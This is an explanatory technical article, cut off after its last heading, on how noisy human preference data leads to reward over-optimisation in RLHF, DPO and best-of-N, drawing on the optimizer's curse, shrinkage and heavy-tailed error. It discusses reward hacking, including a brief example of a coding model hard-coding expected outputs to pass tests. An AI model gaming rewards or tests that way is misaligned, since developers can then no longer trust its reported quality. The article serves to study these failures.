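# Reward over-optimisation from noisy preference data: how chance makes poor responses look good and good ones look bad

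## How comparisons between responses train a language model

Reward over-optimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. A language model assigns a probability to every response that could follow a given text, called the prompt. After a first round of training on large amounts of text, developers want to make good responses more probable. Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. They use these choices to estimate a score, called a reward, and then adjust the model until its responses score highly. The score is only an estimate, and past some point further adjustment keeps raising it while the responses get worse.

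Some of the error in the reward comes from chance. People who see the same two responses do not always choose the same one, and a dataset holds a finite number of choices, so some poor responses are chosen more often than their quality warrants and some good ones less often. This sampling error would vanish with enough comparisons of the same kind, but those comparisons would not remove systematic error, which arises, for instance, when most of the people choosing mistake length for quality.

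### From a choice to a reward

A comparison is a record of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing the two answers preferred the second.

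To get from labels to a number, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the gap between two true rewards fixes the chance of each choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 3 gives the better response a 95% chance. A gap of 1 gives it only a 73% chance, so the worse response wins about 27% of the time, as Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind*. Labels that contradict the order of the true rewards, by chance or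 by mistake, are called label noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, some of this noise is useful, because how often the worse response wins depends on the size of the gap. The labels carry no information about absolute reward levels, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Developers then fit the reward by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the recorded labels would have been most probable:

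$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

In this formula $n$ is the number of comparisons, $x_i$ is the prompt of the $i$-th one, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are its chosen and rejected responses, and $\hat r$ is the learned reward. If 100 people had compared the two answers about South Africa and 73 had chosen the second, the best fit would place the gap at $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. (All logarithms here are natural.)

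Preference datasets seldom repeat one pair that often, so the fit has to generalise from one prompt to another. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method, in which developers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. The network condenses the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the fit amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. The resulting function scores any response, including responses unlike any that people compared.

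### From a reward to a policy

A policy is a model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

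The first term is the average learned reward when prompts come from a distribution $\rho$ and responses from $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over prompts and the new policy's responses. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In practice, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses, scores them and shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones in small steps.

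The problem also has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The exponential deserves attention. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1 in learned reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Errors sit in the same exponent. If the fit overrates a response by 0.5, the policy gives it roughly 150 times the odds it should have against a response that the fit got right.

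Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around this by running the solution backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is identical for both and cancels. What remains can go straight into the maximum-likelihood loss:

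$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)$$

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so fitting the reward and optimising against it become one step, with no separate reward model and no sampling of responses during training. Each update widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, most strongly for pairs that the current policy ranks in the opposite order to the label. DPO still has a learned reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and a misleading label distorts it just as it would distort a separate model. Liu and colleagues caution that DPO and training with a separate reward model may not perform equally well in practice, since which does better depends on how much data there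 is and on what the networks can represent.

Best-of-N optimises without training anything. It draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. Its KL divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula. For any response, let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher. A single draw makes $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of $N$ draws gives it the density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under that density, and since $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, the result is

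$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 1{,}000$ this comes to $6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91$ nats. It grows slowly, reaching only 10 nats at $N = 60{,}000$, the largest value that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The formula is an upper bound because it treats $u$ as continuous. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can far exceed the true divergence. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $N$ becomes. For long responses, the formula is close as long as each response is so improbable that the $N$ draws rarely contain a duplicate.

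Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the results of best-of-N and the KL-penalised objective converge as responses grow longer, though under the heavy simplification that each token (a word or piece of a word) is independent of the others. In actual training runs, however, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL divergence is safer for comparing runs of one method than for comparing two methods.

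### Where developers still use preferences

Many training runs now take their reward from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, but developers still use pairwise preferences as well. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards in 21 environments, then a stage on software engineering, then a separate RLHF stage. NVIDIA trained the reward model for RLHF on public preference datasets and more recently collected human choices. For the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers again collected new preference data and used RLHF as the main method for training a model specialised in chat. DPO also remains in use. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies it before the reinforcement-learning stage, with some of the preference labels coming from a GPT model. According to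 Liu and colleagues, developers use both kinds of reward because a program can assess correctness where it is checkable, but not tone or general helpfulness.

The reward models in these systems no longer closely follow the textbook Bradley-Terry formula. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, reads two candidate responses and writes out their strengths and weaknesses before scoring and ranking them. Most of the theory of over-optimisation from noisy preferences is built on the Bradley-Terry model, so it applies to such systems by analogy.

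### True, learned and gold rewards

The value of a policy is the average true reward of its responses. It is a strong assumption that a true reward, $r^*$, exists. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise and values, so a single $r^*$ for everybody is a simplification even without chance errors in the comparisons. The learned reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the estimate of $r^*$ from comparisons.

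Experimenters cannot observe the true reward, and estimating it from fresh human labels throughout a training run would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, declared its score to be the truth, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised against those. The score of the large model is the gold reward. It lets an experimenter plot the learned reward and its target side by side, at the price that the target is itself only a model of human judgement. Their labels also always favoured the response with the higher gold reward, so they contain no label noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran their experiments both with such clean labels and with labels drawn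 at random from the Bradley-Terry model. (They also use "gold" for the unobserved human reward; here the word refers only to the stand-in.)

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward. Aouad and colleagues call it an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A policy whose true reward is lower than its learned reward is not necessarily over-optimised. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so an optimised policy tends to fall short of its learned reward even while its true reward is still rising.

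Many authors, including Aouad and colleagues and Rashidinejad and Tian, call this phenomenon reward hacking. The term also covers exploiting flaws in a task or a grader, as when a coding model passes a test suite by hard-coding the expected outputs. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), for instance, applies it to tasks with automatically checkable instructions. The subject here is error in rewards learned from preferences. A faulty checker is a separate problem, which more human comparisons would not fix.

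The size of that error for a given response depends heavily on coverage, which is how often the dataset compares that response, or the responses that a given policy produces. Coverage can be low from the start, because developers often reuse comparisons between other models' responses. It can also fall during training, as the optimised policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the data. Where coverage is low, a few noisy labels can determine the learned reward and make a poor response look good or a good one look poor. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, but this does little to reveal the problem, because those comparisons come from the same well-covered region as the training data.

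## Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Choosing responses by their learned reward is a case of an old problem in decision analysis. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate usually gets less than that estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. In the winner's curse, a closely related effect in auctions, the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "winner's curse" to best-of-N, since every extra candidate adds a chance of drawing a response that scores far above its quality.

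The proof takes one line. Let option $i$ have a fixed true value $v_i$ and an unbiased estimate $s_i$, so that $\mathbb{E}[s_i] = v_i$. (For a language model, the options are responses, $v_i$ is the true reward and $s_i$ the learned reward.) Write $w$ for the option with the highest estimate and $b$ for the option with the highest true value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[s_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[s_b] \;=\; v_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_w]$$

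The first inequality holds because the winner's estimate is at least as high as $b$'s. The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased, and the last step holds because no option is truly better than $b$. So the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher if some other option has any chance of outscoring $b$. The errors don't have to be normally distributed. They don't have to be independent either, which matters because a reward model is likely to make similar errors on similar responses.

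Suppose ten responses all have a true value of 0, and each measurement adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The highest measurement averages 1.54, so the best-looking response is overrated by that much on average, even though each measurement is unbiased. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three responses, about 2 with thirty, and 3.24 with a thousand.

### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

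In that example, all ten responses are worth the same, so the user loses nothing whichever one is selected. Only the forecast of how good the winner will be is wrong. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, likewise says that the "curse" in the name refers to an over-optimistic estimate of the result, and that the decisions themselves may be perfectly good.

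Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two harms with an identity:

$$s_w - v_w \;=\; (s_w - v_b) \;+\; (v_b - v_w)$$

The left side is how far the winner falls short of its estimate. The last term is regret, the value lost by not picking the best option. The rest of the right side is the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option. In the example of ten equal responses, regret is zero, so the whole shortfall of 1.54 comes from this gap.

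Once the options differ in value, both harms appear. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the original paper, tabulated three options whose true values lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, each measured with noise of standard deviation 1. At $\Delta = 1$ the winner disappoints by 0.54 on average, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At $\Delta = 3$ the disappointment is down to 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. (The 2006 paper had given 0.22 for the disappointment at $\Delta = 1$, because of an error in the simulation.)

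A correction that helps with one harm may not help with the other. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare treatments, and tried several ways of correcting the winner's estimate. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which estimates the winner's value from data not used to choose it, gave the best forecasts. The uncorrected averages kept regret lowest, because regret depends only on which treatment is chosen and they use all the data to choose it.

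A developer who judges a training run by its learned reward has trouble predicting how good the responses really are. Over-optimisation is a separate problem that concerns which responses training favours, and whether chance errors can cause it depends on how they are distributed across responses.

### Equal noise keeps the ranking

Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that every score adds independent normal noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Given a score $s$, the probability density of the true value $v$ is proportional to

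$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{(s-v)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $v$, so this is again a normal distribution, and its mean lies where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(v-m)/\tau^2 = (s-v)/\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] \;=\; m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It pulls every score towards the mean, by half the distance if $\tau = \sigma$. The winner's score is nearly always above the mean, so shrinkage nearly always lowers it.

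The factor in front of $(s-m)$ is the same for every response, so shrinkage cannot change their order. The response with the highest score still has the highest expected true value, and picking it remains the best choice. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the highest-scoring of ten responses has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the highest-scoring of a thousand, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The true value and the amount by which the score overstates it both more than double. In this model, expected true reward keeps rising with $N$, so over-optimisation never happens.

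Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the wrong forecast by making this adjustment before choosing. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, quotes their recommendation, and one commenter adds the passage that explains why it works. The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the person deciding knows only the estimates. A shrunken estimate is right on average given the raw estimates, and selection depends only on those, so it adds no further bias.

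That guarantee depends on the assumed spread of true values. If a developer assumed $\tau$ was 2 when it was really 1, the factor would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the forecast for the best of ten would be 1.74, still 0.65 too high. The developer would still choose the same option.

This equal-noise model is also the textbook case of what Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their simple version sets the measure equal to the goal plus normal noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. They consider it the most fundamental of their four types and say that it "cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless says it seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Its example is drafting basketball players on height alone. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that such a case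 hardly deserves the name Goodhart, because a seven-foot player is still better on average than one of six foot three, and height is no worse a guide among the tallest than it was before. The objection seems right for the equal-noise case. Regressional Goodhart explains why an optimised policy falls short of its learned reward, but not why the policy would get worse.

Some systematic errors can produce results that look like those of chance errors. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that learned to score length would then select longer answers that are no better, and Gao and colleagues would expect the resulting curves to resemble the regressional case. More comparisons of the same kind would shrink $\sigma^2$, but the model would still give longer answers higher scores.

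### Unequal noise can reverse it

The noise can also differ between responses. Suppose one good response has true value 1 and a score with no error, while twenty poor responses have true value 0 and scores with independent normal errors of standard deviation 2. A given poor response outscores the good one if its error exceeds 1, or half a standard deviation, which happens with probability 0.31. The chance that none of the twenty does so is $0.69^{20}$, or less than 0.1%, so the highest-scoring response is almost always a poor one. Its score averages about 3.7.

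In best-of-N the mix of responses is random. Suppose that half of the reference policy's responses are good and half are poor, with the same scores as before. The best of $N$ is good if at least one draw is good and no poor draw has scored above 1, which has probability

$$0.846^N - 0.346^N$$

Since good responses are worth 1 and poor ones 0, this is also the average true reward.

| $N$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
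|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The winner's learned reward rises at every step, but its true reward peaks at $N = 2$ and by $N = 5$ is lower than with no selection. This over-optimisation occurs even though the errors are unbiased, normal and independent. The only change is that the poor responses have noisier scores than the good ones. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as $N$ grows, the average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

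A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* ran a version of this with imaginary boxes of coins. One box held 50 coins and was labelled correctly. The other nine held 45 each, and their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Five of those nine labels were above 50, and the highest was 60.

Shrinkage still helps here, and this time it changes which response is chosen. If true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the good response's error-free score stays at 1, while each noisy score shrinks to a fifth, because $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2) = 1/(1+4)$. A poor response then needs a raw score above 5 to win. Against twenty poor responses, the good one now comes first about 88% of the time. But the calculation requires the noise level of each response, which a reward model that outputs a single number does not supply. Pessimism, which lowers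 scores in proportion to their uncertainty, also needs an estimate of it.

Learned rewards are likely to be noisier for some responses than for others, because the preference data covers responses unevenly. The noisier responses are not necessarily poor, but where they are, selecting for the highest reward will favour them.

### Heavy-tailed error

Selection can also fail when the noise has the same distribution for every response, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

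Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$, and ask what happens to $V$ among responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold $t$. Their theorem says that under certain conditions

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, the selected responses are on average no better than responses picked at random. The theorem requires the error $X$ and the quality $V$ to be independent, and $V$ to have a finite mean. The error must also be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the tail of $V$ must be lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Under these conditions, a very high score nearly always comes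 from one huge error, so it carries almost no information about quality. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and $V$ has no upper bound, the average quality of the selected responses grows without limit.

A KL penalty does not protect against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any given average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. This result does not require independence. The construction shifts a little probability onto extreme responses. For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ falls as $1/t^3$, and a new policy gives total probability 0.001 to responses scoring above 10,000, which the reference policy produces once in $10^{12}$ draws. This adds more than 10 to the average learned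 reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the scores were normal with standard deviation 1, the same shift would give a KL divergence of about 50,000 nats. When the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can gain almost nothing in true reward.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence grow in an ordinary penalised run, which would allow real improvement.

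In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The limit in Kwa and colleagues' theorem fits the weak law, since the selected responses end up at the reference policy's average. The table above fits the strong law, since selection ends well below that average.

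Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed scores. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were close to normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret but still compatible with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none that a policy could exploit at a small KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They did not search every possible sequence, and light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

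This finding does not explain why Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation, since light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error is not independent, and give an example. The true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward, but very high scores come almost entirely from responses in the noisy range. They state that the average true reward of the selected responses tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. A direct calculation puts the limit at 1, the upper edge of the noisy range. In either case the average stays bounded, whereas with independent light-tailed error it would keep growing. This is the unequal-noise problem again, and on the evidence so far it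 seems a more likely cause of over-optimisation than heavy tails.

### Checking the winner with a second model

A natural response is to stop relying on the score used for selection, and instead choose with one half of the data and evaluate with the other. The drawback is that less data is left for choosing. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) show this trade-off in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, using a portfolio problem with 40 dimensions and 100 observations. Evaluating portfolios on the data used to select them overstated their performance, while five-fold cross-validation, which trains on only four fifths of the data each time, understated it.

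Splitting the data works if the evaluation uses real outcomes. Often there are none, because nobody has tried the chosen option in those cases. Analysts then fit a second model on the held-out data to predict what would have happened. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of the 55 relevant papers they identified in *Management Science* over ten years evaluated their decisions with a fitted model. In 35 of them, it was the same model used to choose the decisions.

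Even a separate evaluation model does not remove all of the bias. The estimated value of a policy is off by the evaluation model's average error over the decisions the policy picks. If that error is pure noise from the second half of the data, it averages out because it is unrelated to which decisions were picked. Splitting the data does not reduce the error if the model is wrong in the same direction every time it is fitted.

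Their example has a single dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. The data are unlimited and free of noise, and the doses were assigned at random. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 0.995. The mean squared error is about 0.003, so the model would look excellent on any ordinary test. The predicted benefit is highest at a dose of 1, where the line predicts 0.995 but the actual benefit is 0. A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so it would appear to confirm the prediction. Random assignment makes the fit good on average over all doses, but choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit leads to the small range where the fit is bad.

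A flexible model that could represent the truth has this problem too. Such models need regularisation, which pulls their estimates towards zero or some other default where data are thin. A bad option that has rarely been tried can then look average in both halves of the data. This error counts as sampling error because it would vanish with enough data, but splitting the sample does not reveal it.

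To see how large the effect can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluating the assignments with a model still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, obtained in the same way, range from 22% to 75%. Some of those gains may still be real, and one of the teams behind the estimates has since developed a method that does not need a model of the outcomes.

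Such model-free methods use only the recorded outcomes of cases where the policy's choice matches what was actually done, and reweight them by the known probability of that assignment. They are unbiased but become very noisy when there are many options. A language model has so many possible responses that the optimised policy's would usually match very few of the recorded ones, so the nearest counterpart is to have people judge that policy's responses afresh. Scoring them with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, is cheaper. This would catch a response that won because of a few lucky labels in the first dataset, but if the labellers for both datasets mistook length for quality, both models would score the same long, poor answers highly.

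## How far a learned reward strays when comparisons are few

A single pair of responses that people compare repeatedly is the easiest case for working out how much coverage reduces the error in a learned reward.

### One pair, many comparisons

Suppose $n$ people compare the same two responses and $w$ of them prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap is the logarithm of wins over losses:

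$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{w}{n-w}$$

If the first response has a true chance $p$ of winning, its share of wins varies between samples with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in that share moves the log-odds by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives an approximate standard error for the gap:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With a true gap of 1, $p$ is 0.73 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.197. The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.71 after ten comparisons and 0.23 after a hundred, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 500. Larger gaps are harder to measure precisely. At a gap of 3, a hundred comparisons still leave a standard error of 0.47, although they leave almost no doubt about which response is better.

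Many preference datasets hold only one label per pair, or a handful. When two responses differ in reward by 1, a single label favours the worse one 27% of the time. A majority of three labels does so 18% of the time, and a majority of nine about 6.5%. It takes fewer labels to order the responses reliably than to estimate the gap accurately. With nine labels, the estimated gap still has a standard error of 0.75. This error matters because the optimised policy depends exponentially on the gap.

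### Unanimous records

The formula gives an infinite estimated gap when one response wins every comparison, because the number of losses is zero. This always happens when a pair has only one label. The loss for $n$ unanimous comparisons is $n\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ grows. For three wins out of three, it is 0.94 at a gap of 1, 0.15 at a gap of 3 and 0.02 at a gap of 5. At a true gap of 1, three labels agree 41% of the time, and about 2% of the time they agree on the worse response.

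*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The fitted reward gap between the first and second responses is roughly correct. The gap between the first and third depends on a single label, so the fit places the third response infinitely far below the first with probability 0.73 and infinitely far above it with probability 0.27. If the third response is placed above, the optimised policy always returns it, even though its true reward is 0. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because a finite penalty cannot offset an infinite difference in reward.

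The same paper uses the term reward overfitting for a reward model whose loss on held-out comparisons rises as training continues. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, had seen this happen after one epoch (one pass through the data). An infinite gap in reward raises the held-out loss even when it favours the better response. In the example, a new person would disagree with that ranking 27% of the time, and the loss on each disagreement is infinite. So a reward model can overfit and still rank the responses correctly. The policy chooses the wrong response here only if the single label is wrong.

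Zhu and colleagues cite a standard theorem that the estimate converges to the true reward as the dataset grows, if each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons. They also prove that for any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the best achievable by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, each comparison includes the third response with probability $1/n$, so it appears in one comparison on average, however large the dataset. It appears exactly once with probability about 37%, and that comparison is mislabelled 27% of the time, so the third response has a single, wrong label in about 10% of datasets.

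Preference datasets for language models resemble the construction more than the theorem about fixed shares, because new prompts bring new responses. Collecting more data then adds new responses with few comparisons each, and adds few comparisons for the old ones. Zhu and colleagues call the behaviour of the loss on such data the root cause of both overfitting and over-optimisation. That claim seems too strong, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed over-optimisation with labels that never contradicted the gold reward, so reversed labels cannot be the only cause.

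In practice, reward models do not reach infinite gaps, because developers stop training early or penalise large weights. Statisticians often keep the gap finite by adding half a win to each side before taking the log-odds. One win and no losses then gives a gap of $\log(1.5/0.5)$, or about 1.1. That is a sensible size, but it still favours whichever response won the single comparison. Iterative data smoothing, the remedy in the 2024 paper, gradually replaces the recorded labels with the model's own predictions.

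DPO has the same weakness. It weights each pair by the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong. At the start of training, every weight is one half, so the correct labels together pull on the policy four times as hard as the wrong ones. If the policy later separates every pair in the correct order by a learned reward gap of 3, the weight is 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.95 for a wrongly labelled one. The wrong labels together then pull five times as hard as the correct ones. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive a condition of this kind and conclude that DPO tends to memorise wrong labels late in training.

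### Four kinds of noise

Papers on noisy preferences use "noise" to mean at least four things, and more data affects each differently. The table shows what happens to the learned gap between two responses when the number of labels is unlimited. The first, second and last rows assume a true gap of 1, which in the last row is the gap before the bias is applied.

| Kind of noise | Example | Wins for the first response | Learned gap |
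|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry chance | People waver, less so when the gap is large | 73% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | As above, but 20% of labels come out reversed | 64% | 0.57 |
| Lasting disagreement | 60% of people always prefer the first response, 40% the second | 60% | 0.41 |
| Shared bias | Everyone credits the second response with an extra 1.5 for its length | 38% | −0.50 |

Randomness that follows the Bradley-Terry model does no lasting damage, because the fit assumes it. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study the case where people are more or less decisive than the model assumes, so that a response with a reward advantage of $\Delta$ wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$. With unlimited labels, the fit then returns every reward gap divided by $\omega$. The responses keep their order and the gaps keep their proportions,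 and a developer could undo the change by dividing $\beta$ by $\omega$ as well.

Lasting disagreement is harder to classify. A learned gap of 0.41 correctly describes a population in which 60% of people prefer the first response, but the gap would be the same if every person wavered and chose that response 60% of the time. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who gave which label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses that information to estimate each annotator's chance of giving each label, given the true preference. The method has to assume that every comparison has one true preference, which the paper presents as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct.

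They also point out that existing methods treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote in training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three wins out of five give an estimated reward gap of 0.41, while five out of five is consistent with any large gap. When a developer keeps only the majority result, both votes are recorded each as a single win, which discards the evidence that people disagreed.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) gives some idea of how these kinds mix in practice. Annotators reviewed labels in a human-feedback dataset, and the researchers sorted the doubtful ones into six groups by cause. The first four were plain mistakes, subjective prompts (such as requests for book recommendations), different criteria for a good response, and different thresholds on the same criterion. In the fifth group both responses were harmful, and in the sixth both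 were false or irrelevant. Only the mistakes resemble random flips. Sampling more annotators would measure differences in criteria more precisely but would not resolve them.

Shared bias is a systematic error, so collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer more certain. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers can introduce such a bias by giving annotators unclear instructions, and the bias then carries over to the model. AI judges also have biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original one. All the AI judges they tested were prone to prefer the padded answer, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others.

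### What random flips can and cannot do

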